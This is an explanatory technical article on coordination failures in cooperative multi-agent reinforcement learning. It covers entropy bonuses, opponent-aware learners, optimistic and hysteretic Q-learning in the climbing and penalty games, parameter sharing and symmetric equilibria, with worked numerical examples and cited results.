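At p = 1/2 the slope is zero and the reward is 2/3. At p = 1/4 the reward is 10/13, or about 0.77, so the agent can gain at least 4/39 by changing only its own policy. The gradient does not reflect this gain because it averages over the hidden positions. Choosing left slightly more often helps when the marker is at L and hurts equally when it is at R, so the two effects cancel.

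This example disproves the equivalence, but learning would not normally stop there. The policy p = 1/2 is the worst one available, and the slightest bias in either direction grows until the agent almost always moves the same way. With a small change to the 2/1 game, however, learning can get stuck. Suppose one agent acts twice, with the same observation each time and no memory, and receives a reward of 2 for playing a twice, 1 for playing b twice and 0 otherwise. If p is the probability of playing a, then J(p) = 2p² + (1 − p)², and p = 0 is a local maximum worth 1. The agent could get 2 without a partner, but it has to coordinate its two actions, and gradient learning treats them much as it treats the actions of two agents.

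If a policy can depend on the agent's whole history, each history acts as a state, and the single-agent guarantee applies again as long as the current policy reaches every history. Practical agents with short or compressed memories lack this guarantee.

### Removing the trap with randomness

Training objectives often include a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how random a policy is. For an agent with two actions, the entropy is h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and about 0.69 if it takes each with equal probability. With a bonus of weight τ, the agents maximise J(p, q) + τ[h(p) + h(q)].

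Zhang and colleagues prove that a strong enough entropy bonus restores convergence to a global optimum of the objective that includes the bonus. The entropy term curves downward everywhere, and if τ is large enough it outweighs any upward curvature in J, leaving a single peak. The theorem also requires every action to keep a minimum probability throughout learning.

The price is easy to compute in the 2/1 game. At a stationary point,

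ln(p/(1 − p)) = (3q − 1)/τ,

and the same equation holds with p and q exchanged. All solutions have p = q. For τ below about 0.32 there are two peaks, and above it there is one. The last column below leaves out the bonus.

| Weight τ | Peaks | Probability of playing a | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | Almost 0 or almost 1 | 1.00 or 2.00 |
| 0.33 | 1 | 0.998 | 1.99 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 | 1.66 |
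| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

A designer who knew the game could choose a weight just above 0.32, and the agents would lose almost no reward. A proof based on curvature requires a weight of at least 0.75, where the whole landscape becomes concave, and at that weight the agents lose 17% of the reward. Above 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, they do worse than they would at the corner the bonus was meant to help them avoid. They can recover the lost reward after training by always taking their more likely action, which is action a for every weight that leaves one peak.

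Garrido-Merchán explains the effect without referring to exploration. With the bonus, an agent's best response shifts gradually as q changes, instead of jumping from one action to the other at q = 1/3. If τ is large enough, any difference between two possible partners produces a smaller difference in the agent's response, so repeated responses converge to the same point from every starting point.

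This is a poor outcome if the game has tied conventions. In the matching game, where both conventions pay 1, the equation becomes ln(p/(1 − p)) = (2q − 1)/τ. For τ of at least 1/2, the only solution is (1/2, 1/2), and the agents match half the time. Playing the more likely action doesn't help, because both are equally likely. For smaller τ there are two peaks again, one near each convention. No τ gives a single peak near one convention, because swapping the action names leaves the game unchanged and so must leave a single peak unchanged too. Strong entropy can make separate training runs agree, but *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) found that the policy they agree on can be extremely poor, even when the agents take their most likely actions afterwards.

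### Learners that anticipate each other

Plain gradient learners ignore that their partners are also about to change. Several methods try to correct this. In *look-ahead*, an agent predicts its partner's next gradient step, of length η, and computes its own gradient against the predicted policy. Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA, also accounts for how the agent's own change would alter the partner's step. Researchers developed LOLA for self-interested agents, and it can lead them to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

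With a shared reward, look-ahead learning and LOLA can both do worse than plain gradient learning. *Coordinating Fully-Cooperative Agents Using Hierarchical Learning Anticipation* (Bighashdel, de Geus and colleagues, 2023) studies a matching game in which the reward for a mismatch is g lower than for a match. It proves that plain gradient learners never end in a mismatch unless they start exactly at the saddle. Look-ahead learners can end in one if g is above 1/(2η), and LOLA learners can if g is above 1/(4η).

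For example, let g = 1 and η = 1, with agent 1 playing a with probability 0.6 and agent 2 with probability 0.4. Plain learners would move towards each other. With look-ahead, agent 1 predicts that agent 2 will rise to 0.6, so it moves further towards a. Agent 2 predicts that agent 1 will fall to 0.4, so it moves further towards b. Eventually agent 1 always plays a and agent 2 always plays b, each predicting that the other is about to switch. This is the worst outcome in the game and not a Nash equilibrium, but the learning rule makes it stable. The condition on g also means that multiplying all the rewards by ten, without shortening the prediction, can make a safe pair of learners unsafe.

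Bighashdel and colleagues fix this by ranking the agents. The leader predicts the follower's step, and the follower responds to the step the leader has planned. With two actions, this removes the stable mismatches for every value of g. They also tested a game with three actions, where two lead to tied optima worth 10 and the third leads to a safe equilibrium worth 2. Ranked agents reached a reward of 10 for every mismatch penalty tested, over 500 random starts per penalty. However, the agents still have to agree on who leads.

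*K-Level Policy Gradients for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Reddi, Tiboni and colleagues, 2025) repeats the prediction instead. Each agent computes a step against its partners' current policies, then recomputes it against their updated policies, and so on for K rounds, always starting from its own original policy. The predictions converge if the step size η is below 1/(L(n − 1)), where n is the number of agents and L measures how strongly one agent's gradient depends on the others' policies. In the matching game L is 2g, so this gives the same safe range of η as look-ahead.

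Reddi and colleagues tested the method on combat scenarios from the video game StarCraft II and on simulated robots in which different agents control different joints. With two rounds of prediction added to a standard algorithm, it matched or beat every alternative on 9 of 11 maps in one StarCraft benchmark. In another, it was the only method to win more than 5% of games on two notoriously hard maps. Two rounds gave most of the benefit, and the amount of computation rose roughly in line with the number of rounds.

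However, the guarantee is only for convergence to a local Nash equilibrium. In the 2/1 game, look-ahead with η below 1/3 makes p + q move away from 2/3 faster, at a rate of 3 + 9η instead of 3, but the dividing line stays at p + q = 2/3. Agents that start below this line each predict that the other will play b even more often, so they reach the worse corner sooner.

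## Why learners settle for the safer, worse solution

Agents that fail to match in the 2/1 game lose only the reward they could have earned. Many tasks also carry a penalty for a failed attempt. If a crate takes three robots to lift and only two try, it tips over. If the robots can instead do safer work for a lower reward, they often learn to do that, even if all of them have seen the higher reward for lifting.

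Early in training, agents explore by acting partly at random. Each agent estimates an action's value as the average reward it has received for that action, whatever its partners were doing at the time. If an action is rewarded only when the partners choose the matching actions, its average is low, so the agent plays it less. This lowers the average for the partners' matching actions, so they play those less too. By the time exploration ends, no agent is attempting the better solution.

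The computer scientist R. P. Wiegand named this effect *relative overgeneralisation* in 2004. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes it as agents converging to a worse joint policy because each has overfitted to its partners' poor behaviour.

### The climbing and penalty games

Researchers still study the effect with two games from Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*. This is the climbing game:

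| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 1 plays c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The team earns the most when both agents play a. Both playing b is a second equilibrium. Both playing c is not an equilibrium, because agent 1 could raise the reward from 5 to 6 by switching to b.

The penalty game has two team optima and a safe equilibrium at b. The number k is zero or negative.

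| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays a** | 10 | 0 | k |
| **Agent 1 plays b** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays c** | k | 0 | 10 |

If the partner picks each action a third of the time, the average rewards are as follows.

| | Action a | Action b | Action c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Climbing, agent 1** | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 |
| **Climbing, agent 2** | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 |
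| **Penalty, either agent** | (10 + k)/3 | 0.67 | (10 + k)/3 |

In the climbing game, both agents start by favouring c, which is not part of any pure equilibrium. If the partner plays b and c equally often when it isn't playing a, agent 1 should play a only if its partner does so at least 61% of the time. For agent 2, the threshold is 65%.

In the penalty game, the safe action b has the highest average payoff when 10 + k is less than 2, which means k is below −8. At k = −100, actions a and c average −30, and a partner that splits its other choices evenly would have to play a about 84% of the time for action a to do better than b. A larger penalty therefore enlarges the safe solution's basin of attraction.

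Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, define a related property of the payoffs. A joint policy π̂ *shadows* an equilibrium π̄ if some agent i has a policy πᵢ for which

J(πᵢ, π̄₋ᵢ) < min J(πⱼ, π̂₋ⱼ),

where the minimum runs over every agent j and every policy πⱼ. In words, the worst result of one agent deviating from π̄ is worse than the worst result of one agent deviating from π̂. In the climbing game, a lone deviation from either equilibrium can cost the team 30, while a lone deviation from both playing c never pays less than 0. Both equilibria are therefore *shadowed equilibria*. In the penalty game, the safe equilibrium shadows the two optima for every negative k, although the averages against a random partner favour it only below −8. Shadowing is a warning sign in the payoffs, but whether learning fails also depends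 on how the partner behaves.

### Agents that can see their partner's actions

Claus and Boutilier used Q-learning, in which an agent keeps an estimate Q(u) of the reward for each action u. After playing u and receiving reward r, it moves the estimate part of the way towards r:

Q(u) ← Q(u) + α(r − Q(u)),

where α is the learning rate. The agent chooses actions with probabilities proportional to e^(Q(u)/T). The temperature T starts high, which makes the choices nearly random, and then falls.

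They compared two kinds of agent. An *independent learner* estimates the value of each of its own actions and ignores its partner. A *joint-action learner* observes its partner's actions and estimates the value of every cell of the table. It also counts how often its partner has taken each action, as the agents in Boutilier's matching game do. To value one of its own actions, it averages the cells for that action, weighted by those frequencies.

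Joint-action learners did only slightly better than independent learners in a plain matching game, and in the penalty game both kinds became less likely to reach an optimum as the penalty grew. Joint-action learners eventually know the whole payoff table, but this makes little difference because they average each action's payoffs over their partner's past behaviour before choosing. The result is nearly the same number that an independent learner estimates directly.

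In the climbing game, the agents first settled on c. Agent 1 then discovered that b gave a reward of 6 when agent 2 played c, and switched. Agent 2 later switched to b too, which raised the reward to 7, and they stayed there. With joint-action learners, the second switch took a long time because agent 2 had seen agent 1 play c many times and needed many contrary observations to outweigh that history.

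Claus and Boutilier also argue that both kinds of learner converge to an equilibrium if exploration fades suitably and the learners keep trying every action. As with gradient learning, the equilibrium need not be the best one. Leaving it usually takes several exploratory moves close together, which becomes less likely as exploration fades.

### Five sources of failure

Matignon and colleagues list five difficulties for independent learners.

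| Difficulty | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Pareto-selection | The game has several team optima whose parts do not mix |
| Non-stationarity | Each agent's environment changes as its partners learn |
| Stochasticity | An agent cannot tell a random reward from a change in its partners' behaviour |
| Alter-exploration | Partners' exploratory actions disturb what an agent has learned |
| Shadowed equilibria | Penalties for lone deviations make good actions look bad |

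Alter-exploration gets worse as the team grows. If each of n agents explores with probability ε, at least one explores with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.1 this is 19% with two agents and 65% with ten.

The timing of exploration also matters. Matignon and colleagues ran independent Q-learning on the penalty game with k = −100, starting at a temperature of 5,000 and multiplying it by a fixed factor each round. The agents found an optimum in none of the trials with a factor of 0.9, in 97% with 0.997 and in 73% with 0.998. The agents can therefore learn an optimum, but the right schedule is hard to guess. In the climbing game, even the best schedule they found succeeded in only 16% of trials.

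More exploration alone does not solve the problem, because the partner's exploration lowers the average reward. Zhao and colleagues tested two general exploration methods, one that adds noise to the learning signal and one that coordinates the agents' exploration. Both earned 7 per round in the climbing game and 2 per round in the penalty game for every penalty of 25 or more.

### Why a centralised critic does not help

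During centralised training, a critic can estimate the reward of every joint action. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) prove in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that such a critic gives the same expected gradient as a separate critic for each agent, provided that both are accurate and use the agents' histories. Under those conditions, centralising the critic does not change the direction in which the policies move on average, although many researchers had expected it to improve coordination.

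In the climbing game, the centralised critic learns that both agents playing a is worth 11. But when agent 1 updates its probability of playing a, agent 2's action is sampled from its own policy. If agent 2 chooses uniformly at random, the critic returns 11, −30 and 0 equally often, and the average is −6.33, as before. The centralised critic moves this averaging from value learning, where the separate critic does it, to the policy update. It also makes the gradient estimates at least as noisy, because each update depends on the partner's sampled action.

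Lyu and colleagues ran both methods 50 times on the climbing game, and both converged to action c, for a reward of 5. A single controller for both agents always found the reward of 11.

### Remedies that change the average

The simplest remedy is to ignore bad results. In *distributed Q-learning*, which Lauer and Riedmiller introduced in 2000, an agent raises its estimate when an action does better than expected and never lowers it. In a one-step game, the estimate for each action becomes the best reward the agent has ever received for it. Agent 1 in the climbing game then values a at 11, b at 7 and c at 5. With an extra rule for ties, this method provably finds a team optimum if rewards and state transitions are deterministic.

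*Hysteretic* Q-learning is a milder version. It uses the learning rate α when an estimate rises and a smaller rate β when it falls. Let ρ = β/α. Against a random partner in the penalty game, small steps bring the estimates to the point where the upward and downward moves balance:

Q(a) = (10 + ρk)/(1 + 2ρ) and Q(b) = 2/(1 + 2ρ),

as long as Q(a) is not negative. The rule therefore acts as if the penalty were ρk instead of k, and a beats b if ρk is above −8. With k = −100, ρ has to be below 0.08.

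*Lenient* learners, which Panait, Sullivan and Luke introduced in 2006, ignore most low rewards at first and ignore fewer each time they use an action. The reasoning is that early failures mostly reflect a partner's exploration, while later ones are more informative. The designer has to tune the declines in leniency and exploration together, which Matignon and colleagues consider the method's main drawback.

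They also tested a rule of their own, *recursive frequency maximum Q-value*, or recursive FMQ. It sets an action's value between its average and maximum rewards, closer to the maximum if the agent receives that maximum often. The table shows how often each method found a team optimum with the best settings they could find. A dash means they did not run the test.

| Method | Penalty, k = −100 | Climbing | Climbing, one random reward | Climbing, all rewards random |
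|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 97% | 16% | – | – |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100% | 100% | 7% | – |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Recursive FMQ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 58% |

Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022) later applied the same idea to policy-gradient methods in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They use a centralised critic but replace the average over the partners' actions with a maximum, so each agent values an action as if its partners will do whatever suits that action best. This is reasonable with a shared reward, since the partners want the same outcome. The method reached an optimum in both games and in a three-agent version of the climbing game.

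Pareto Actor-Critic also helped in a longer task in which two agents have to pick up food together. The reward is 1 for a success and −0.6 for a failed attempt. If both agents are next to the food and one picks among its five actions at random, the other's average reward for an attempt is 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.6 = −0.28, so an ordinary learner is likely to stop trying. In the two-agent version of this task, only Pareto Actor-Critic and an extension of it got a reward much above zero.

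Finding the maximum takes a lot of computation because the number of combinations of partners' actions grows exponentially with the size of the team. The extension reduces the computation by adding up values for single agents and pairs. It failed in the three-agent climbing game, which Christianos and colleagues attribute to rewards that depend on all three agents together.

Zhao and colleagues found a way to make policy gradients optimistic with less computation. Policy gradient methods of this kind compute an *advantage*, the amount by which a result exceeds the critic's estimate, and make the action more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Zhao and colleagues replace every negative advantage with zero. Suppose a team in the penalty game currently averages a reward of 1. A match on *a* then has an advantage of 9, a match on *b* has an advantage of 1, and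 every mismatch counts as zero, however large the penalty. Action *a* becomes more likely relative to *b* if the partner plays *a* more than one ninth as often as *b*.

They added this change to MAPPO, a widely used policy gradient method with a centralised critic.

| Reward per round | MAPPO | MAPPO with clipped advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing | 7 | 11 |
| Penalty, k = 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Penalty, k from −25 to −100 | 2 | 10 |

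The clipped version also beat strong alternatives on 13 of 19 tasks, including simulated robots and a cooking game, and matched them on the rest. On the robot tasks it learned more slowly at first, because it ignores every result that is worse than expected.

However, Christianos and colleagues report that ordinary MAPPO reaches an optimum in the penalty game at k = −100, where Zhao and colleagues found that it earns only 2. Neither group explains the difference. Training settings may be responsible, since the exploration schedule strongly affected Q-learning in the same game.

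### Optimism as a taste for risk

Until recently, most of these methods were rules of thumb. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put them on a firmer footing with a measure from the theory of financial risk. For a one-step game, the agents maximise

(1/β) ln E[e^(βr)]

instead of the expected reward E[r]. Here β is a positive number that sets the degree of optimism and has nothing to do with the hysteretic learning rate. As β approaches zero, the formula gives the ordinary average, and as β grows, it approaches the best reward that can occur.

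The same quantity has a second form:

max over π̂ of { E_π̂[r] − KL(π̂‖π)/β },

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a policy π̂ departs from the current joint policy π. The agents therefore score their policy by the best nearby alternative, minus a charge for the distance to it. That alternative need not be a product policy. It can correlate the agents' actions as a central controller would, so the agents get some credit for coordination they have not yet achieved.

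The table applies the different valuations to the penalty game with k = −100 and a random partner.

| Valuation | Action a or c | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | −30 | 0.67 |
| Hysteretic, ρ = 0.1 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Hysteretic, ρ = 0.01 | 8.82 | 1.96 |
| Risk-seeking, β = 0.04 | −4.46 | 0.68 |
| Risk-seeking, β = 0.1 | 2.15 | 0.71 |
| Best case | 10 | 2 |

A little optimism is not enough here. The risk-seeking formula favours a over b only if β is above about 0.08.

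Zhang and colleagues tested their risk-seeking method in a small grid world where the best position for the two agents is next to penalties of −10 and a worse position is safe. Ordinary learners spent most of their time at the safe position, while risk-seeking learners spent most of theirs at the best one. The gain was small in a task where two agents balance a ball on a table. The best risk-seeking version scored 169.2, against 167.9 for hysteretic Q-learning and 167.1 for independent Q-learning, but its results varied less between runs.

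The theory also shows that, among deterministic policies, the stationary points of the new objective are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game, provided that every state can be a starting state. Optimism changes which equilibrium the agents are likely to reach, but it doesn't remove the poor equilibria, and agents that start at one will stay there. Garrido-Merchán therefore classifies optimism, leniency and hysteresis as a "selection device" to combine with other learning algorithms.

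Agents can also abandon a good action because their policies cannot represent it alongside a safer one. When actions are continuous, such as the force on a joint, programs often draw them from a bell curve, which has a single peak. Zhang, Balim and Li (2026), in *Decentralized Diffusion Policy Learning for Enhanced Exploration in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a task with modest rewards near two separate actions, one of which occasionally leads to a much larger reward. A flexible policy develops a peak at each action, but a bell curve centred between them stays there and narrows until the agent almost never tries either.

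The paper proves that, under its assumptions, n agents who all have to make this discovery succeed with probability at most 0.45ⁿ, which is about 20% for two agents and under 2% for five. It proposes representing each policy with a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators, because the resulting distribution over actions can have several peaks. This improved results on several benchmarks. Diffusion policies help agents keep trying different actions, but each agent still values its actions by averaging over its partners' behaviour, so the effect seen in the climbing game remains.

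### Random rewards and tied optima

Optimistic learners assume that a bad result came from a partner's mistake and that a good result can be repeated. Both assumptions fail if rewards are random. In the version of the climbing game with one random reward, when both agents play b, the reward is 14 or 0 with equal probability, which still averages 7. An agent that remembers only the best result values b at 14 and a at 11, so it prefers b. This is why distributed Q-learning fell from 100% to 7%.

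Milder optimism has the same problem to a lesser degree. If the partner always matches, hysteretic Q-learning values b at 14/(1 + ρ), which is more than 11 if ρ is below 0.27. But the penalty game with k = −100 requires ρ to be below 0.08, so no single setting suits both games. The risk-seeking formula also overvalues b if β is above about 0.22, and its learning rule for longer tasks assumes that a joint action always leads to the same next state.

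Ignoring penalties can hurt performance even when the agents complete their task. Matignon and colleagues had two predators chase a randomly moving prey on a grid, with penalties for collisions and for attacking without support. Fully optimistic agents made about 25 captures per trial, while hysteretic agents made about 40. The optimistic agents also incurred 6,109 penalties in the last thousand trials, compared with 2,325 for independent Q-learning.

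Optimism also gives agents no reason to choose one team optimum over another. In the penalty game, actions a and c both have a best-case value of 10. Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learner that explored according to these best-case values did poorly at k = −10 because the two agents often aimed for different optima. When they weighted each best-case value by the estimated probability that the partner would play the matching action, the agents reached an optimum every time. An equal mixture of the best-case value and the ordinary average also worked, and the agents lost less reward while learning.

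Christianos and colleagues saw the same failure in Friend Q-learning, which also assumes that partners will cooperate perfectly. It solved the climbing game, but in the penalty game the agents sometimes aimed for different optima and received −100. Pareto Actor-Critic reached an optimum in the penalty game, although its objective assigns equal value to a and c, so something else in training must have broken the tie.

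Lauer and Riedmiller's extra rule breaks ties. An agent changes its policy only when it finds an action with a strictly higher value than its current one. The first time two agents receive a reward of 10, both switch to the actions they just played, and they do not change again. This works because both agents experience the same success at the same moment, so it does not help agents that trained separately.

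### Risk dominance and payoff dominance

Game theorists have long studied a similar choice in the stag hunt. In the version that Christianos and colleagues use, two agents earn 4 each if both play A and 2 each if both play B. If they differ, the one playing A gets 0 and the one playing B gets 3. Both playing A is the *payoff-dominant* equilibrium because each agent earns more there. Both playing B is the *risk-dominant* equilibrium. In a symmetric game like this one, that means B is the better reply to a partner who is equally likely to play A or B, because B then averages 2.5 and A averages 2.

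The risk-dominant equilibrium of a two-by-two game is the one with the larger product of the two agents' losses from deviating alone. Here the product is (4 − 3)² = 1 for A and (2 − 0)² = 4 for B, so B is risk-dominant.

Noise can push learners towards the risk-dominant equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán analyses *log-linear learning*, in which agents take turns choosing an action with probability proportional to e^(payoff/T), where the payoff is calculated against the other agent's current action and T sets the level of noise. In a stag hunt whose equilibria are worth 4 and 3, agents with very little noise spend 99.995% of their time at the one worth 3.

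The stag hunt is not a common-payoff game, however, since the agents' rewards differ when their actions do. With two agents, two actions and a shared reward, the better equilibrium is always risk-dominant. Let the reward be A if both play a, B if both play b, x if only agent 1 plays a and y if only agent 2 does. Against a partner that picks each action with equal probability, b has the higher expected reward for agent 1 only if A + x < B + y, and for agent 2 only if A + y < B + x. Adding the two inequalities gives A < B. If a is the better solution, b can therefore have the higher expected reward for at most one of the agents.

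A third action can lead both agents away from the better solution, as in the climbing and penalty games, and so can a third agent. Suppose the three robots earn 10 if all of them lift the crate, −30 if two lift and it tips over, 0 if one lifts and nothing moves, and 2 if all do other work. If its two partners choose at random, a robot that lifts averages (10 − 30 − 30 + 0)/4 = −12.5, and one that does other work averages (−30 + 0 + 0 + 2)/4 = −7. All three robots therefore start by moving away from the better solution.

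Log-linear learning also behaves differently when the reward is shared. At low noise it favours the joint action with the highest common reward, so in the penalty game it favours the two optima. Suppose both agents are playing b, with k = −100 and T = 0.5. The agent whose turn it is has about a 3.5% chance of switching to a or c, which lowers the reward from 2 to 0. If its partner revises next, the partner will almost certainly play the matching action, because it can see the agent's new action. The penalty of 100 hardly matters, because neither agent averages over its partner's exploration. But the agents have to take turns, and each has to know what every action would earn against its partner's current one, whereas independent learners know only the rewards they have received.

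## When all agents must follow the same policy

The learners described so far each adjust their own policy, but designers often train a single policy and run a copy of it in every agent. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) describes this method, called *parameter sharing*, as standard for teams of interchangeable agents. All the agents' experience trains the same network, so learning needs less data, and a larger team needs no extra policies. Sharing also shrinks the search. If ten agents each have 128 deterministic plans, there are 128¹⁰ joint plans, but only 128 of them give every agent the same plan.

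Copies of one policy can still act differently, because each responds to what it observes. But if two copies observe the same thing, they choose each action with the same probability. This lowers their expected reward if the task requires them to do different things at that moment.

### The taxi game with one policy

Let ρ be a reordering of the agents. It is a *player symmetry* of a common-payoff game if

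J(π₁, …, πₙ) = J(π_ρ(1), …, π_ρ(n))

for every joint policy. (Games can also have symmetries among the names of actions and states, which matter when separately trained agents meet.) In the taxi game from Emmons and colleagues, which pays 2 if the taxis split up and 1 if they don't, exchanging the taxis is a player symmetry. It stops being one if each taxi has a permit for only one destination. Vehicles that differ can also form a symmetric game, provided that the designer has to write one plan for all of them before knowing which will start where, and every assignment is equally likely.

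If both taxis go to work with the same probability p, they split up with probability 2p(1 − p), and the expected reward is

J(p) = 1 + 2p(1 − p).

The best common policy is p = 1/2, a coin toss, which earns 1.5. When the agents have separate policies, this point is a saddle because the reward rises to 1.52 at (0.6, 0.4) and falls to 1.48 at (0.6, 0.6). Sharing a policy forces both probabilities to change together, so any move away from this point lowers the reward, and the point becomes a maximum. Agents with separate policies move away from it after almost any disturbance, while agents that share a policy converge to it from every starting point.

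The loss can be much larger. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which n agents earn 1 if the first half of the team all play one action and the second half all play the other, and 0 otherwise. The best shared policy is again for each agent to toss a coin, which succeeds with probability 2/2ⁿ, or 12.5% for four agents and 0.2% for ten. If any even split earned the reward, ten agents would succeed 25% of the time.

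Private information can partly break the tie. Suppose two robots want a resource that only one can use. It is worth 6 to a robot with high need and 4 to one with low need, both needs are equally likely, and each robot knows only its own. If both act cautiously, one of them gets the resource at random. If only one acts aggressively, it gets the resource, and if both do, they destroy it. Under the best common policy, a robot is always cautious when its need is low and aggressive one time in six when its need is high, which gives an average reward of 5.04. (The example comes from Emmons and colleagues, who report 4.28, but their payoffs give 5.04.) The average rises to 5.25 if the robots can follow different policies, with robot 1 aggressive whenever its need is high and robot 2 always cautious.

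A designer can also have agents share policies within groups instead of across the whole team. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, four robots at the corners of a square each hold food or drink, and the guests at each corner can reach their own robot and the two next to it. The guests at a corner score 2 if they can reach both food and drink, 1 if they can reach only drink, and 0 without drink. If all four robots share a policy, the best total is 6.63. If only robots at opposite corners share a policy, one pair can hold food and the other drink, and the total is 8.

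*When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2025) offers a test for whether agents that divide their effort among tasks can earn more by behaving differently from one another. The result depends on how the agents' efforts on a task combine into a score for that task, and how the scores combine into the reward. Suppose two agents each divide one unit of effort between two tasks, and the reward is the sum of the scores. Agents that divide their effort identically earn 1 whether a task's score is the larger or the smaller of the two efforts. Agents that specialise in different tasks earn 2 if the score is the larger effort and 0 if it is the smaller.

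### Why no agent can improve the team alone

A joint policy is symmetric if all agents that player symmetries can exchange follow the same policy. Emmons and colleagues prove that in a common-payoff game, every local optimum among symmetric joint policies is a Nash equilibrium. So if no small change that keeps the joint policy symmetric raises the shared payoff, then no change, however large, by a single agent raises it either.

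The proof is by contradiction. Suppose n interchangeable agents share a policy that earns J, and one of them could raise this to J + g by always playing action a. Now let every agent play a with a small extra probability ε and otherwise follow the old policy. The chance that exactly one agent switches is about nε, while the chance that two or more switch is of order ε². The new reward is therefore

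J + nεg + (a term of order ε²).

If ε is small enough, the expected gain from one agent switching alone outweighs the expected loss from several switching at once, however bad that outcome is. A small change to the shared policy would then improve it, so it was not a local optimum.

An equilibrium in which all agents follow the same policy is not always the best common policy. If each group of passengers is so large that it needs both taxis, the taxis are playing the matching game. Tossing coins is still an equilibrium, but it is now the worst common policy instead of the best.

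The theorem implies that when taxis run identical software, an owner who cares about the team's result cannot improve it by changing only their own taxi. If each agent's payoff instead differs from a common payoff by at most ε, an agent can gain at most 2ε by deviating alone. The proof requires that agents can move a little probability onto any single action, which a bell-curve policy over continuous actions cannot do.

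A designer who suspects that sharing a policy has lowered the team's reward might keep training one copy while holding the others fixed. This cannot help at a symmetric local optimum, because the reward rises only if at least two agents change. The Nash gap can therefore be zero even when the team misses a quarter of the possible reward in the taxi game, or 99.8% of it in the ten-agent game from Kuba and colleagues.

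### Stability when several agents change

In a second theorem, Emmons and colleagues consider small changes that several agents make at once, each in its own direction. They show that, except in degenerate games, a symmetric local optimum is also a local optimum among all joint policies if and only if it is deterministic.

In a deterministic equilibrium of a non-degenerate game, at most one agent is indifferent between its action and another. If several agents each deviate with a small probability ε, the reward falls, because the loss from agents deviating alone is of order ε and any gain from deviating together is at most of order ε². If the agents randomise in equilibrium, each is indifferent among the actions it uses, so an agent that switches among them alone does not change the reward. Some combination of simultaneous switches does change it, and the agents can shift towards one that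 raises it.

Degenerate games are an exception because an agent can sometimes leave a deterministic solution without lowering the reward. Suppose two agents share a reward of 1 if either plays a, slightly more than 1 if one plays b and the other c, and −10 if both play b or both play c. The best symmetric policy is for both to play a. But the reward is still 1 if only one agent switches from a, so the expected reward rises if one agent sometimes plays b instead and the other sometimes plays c.

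Emmons and colleagues used the GAMUT game generator to test how often the best symmetric policy is mixed, meaning that it randomises between actions. They drew 100 games for each combination of two to five agents and two to five actions. Because finding the true optimum is NP-hard, they searched each game 20 times from random starting points, ten times with a standard optimiser and ten with replicator dynamics, and kept the best result. When the payoffs were random, the best symmetric policy was mixed, and therefore unstable, in 36% to 60% of games, depending on the size of the game. It was never mixed in games designed to give the highest payoff when all agents choose the same action.

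The smallest case, with two agents and two actions, shows where the instability comes from. A symmetric game of this size has three payoffs: one if both agents play a, one if both play b, and one if they differ. The best common policy randomises exactly when the payoff for differing is the highest, which happens in a third of random games (36% in the sample). The problem is therefore more or less common in real tasks depending on how often they reward agents for doing different things, which can't be inferred from random payoffs.

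Emmons and colleagues tested how much reward the unstable solutions could lose. They changed the agents' payoffs by tiny amounts chosen to do the most damage, then let all the agents switch to best responses at once. The average reward fell by between 56% and 90%. In the taxi game, a tiny bonus for driving home would send both taxis home and cut the reward from 1.5 to 1.

A simple common policy can still be the best choice. Suppose ten robots receive a shared reward of 1 if all play a, 1 + ε if exactly one plays b and the other nine play c, and 0 otherwise. If every robot plays b with probability 1/10 and c otherwise, exactly one plays b about 39% of the time, and no common policy makes this more likely. Always playing a is therefore the best common policy unless the reward for one b and nine c's is more than about 2.58. It is also stable, because the reward falls to 0 if a single robot switches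 to another action.

Restricting the search to symmetric policies can make it harder. Without this restriction, a program given the full payoff table can find a team optimum by reading every cell once. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* that finding an equilibrium that respects a given set of symmetries is as hard as the general problem that gradient descent solves. In the GAMUT games, the rate at which a single run found the best known solution was as low as 24%, although the best of ten runs found it in at least 87% of games.

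### What factored value functions cannot represent

Methods that learn values instead of policies have the same difficulty. A table of values for every joint action grows exponentially with the number of agents, so many methods use *value factorisation*, which builds the joint value from one function per agent, Qᵢ(uᵢ). Each agent can then independently pick the action with its own highest value. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) adds the agents' values together. QMIX, a popular successor, can combine them with any *monotonic* function, meaning one that never falls when an agent's value rises.

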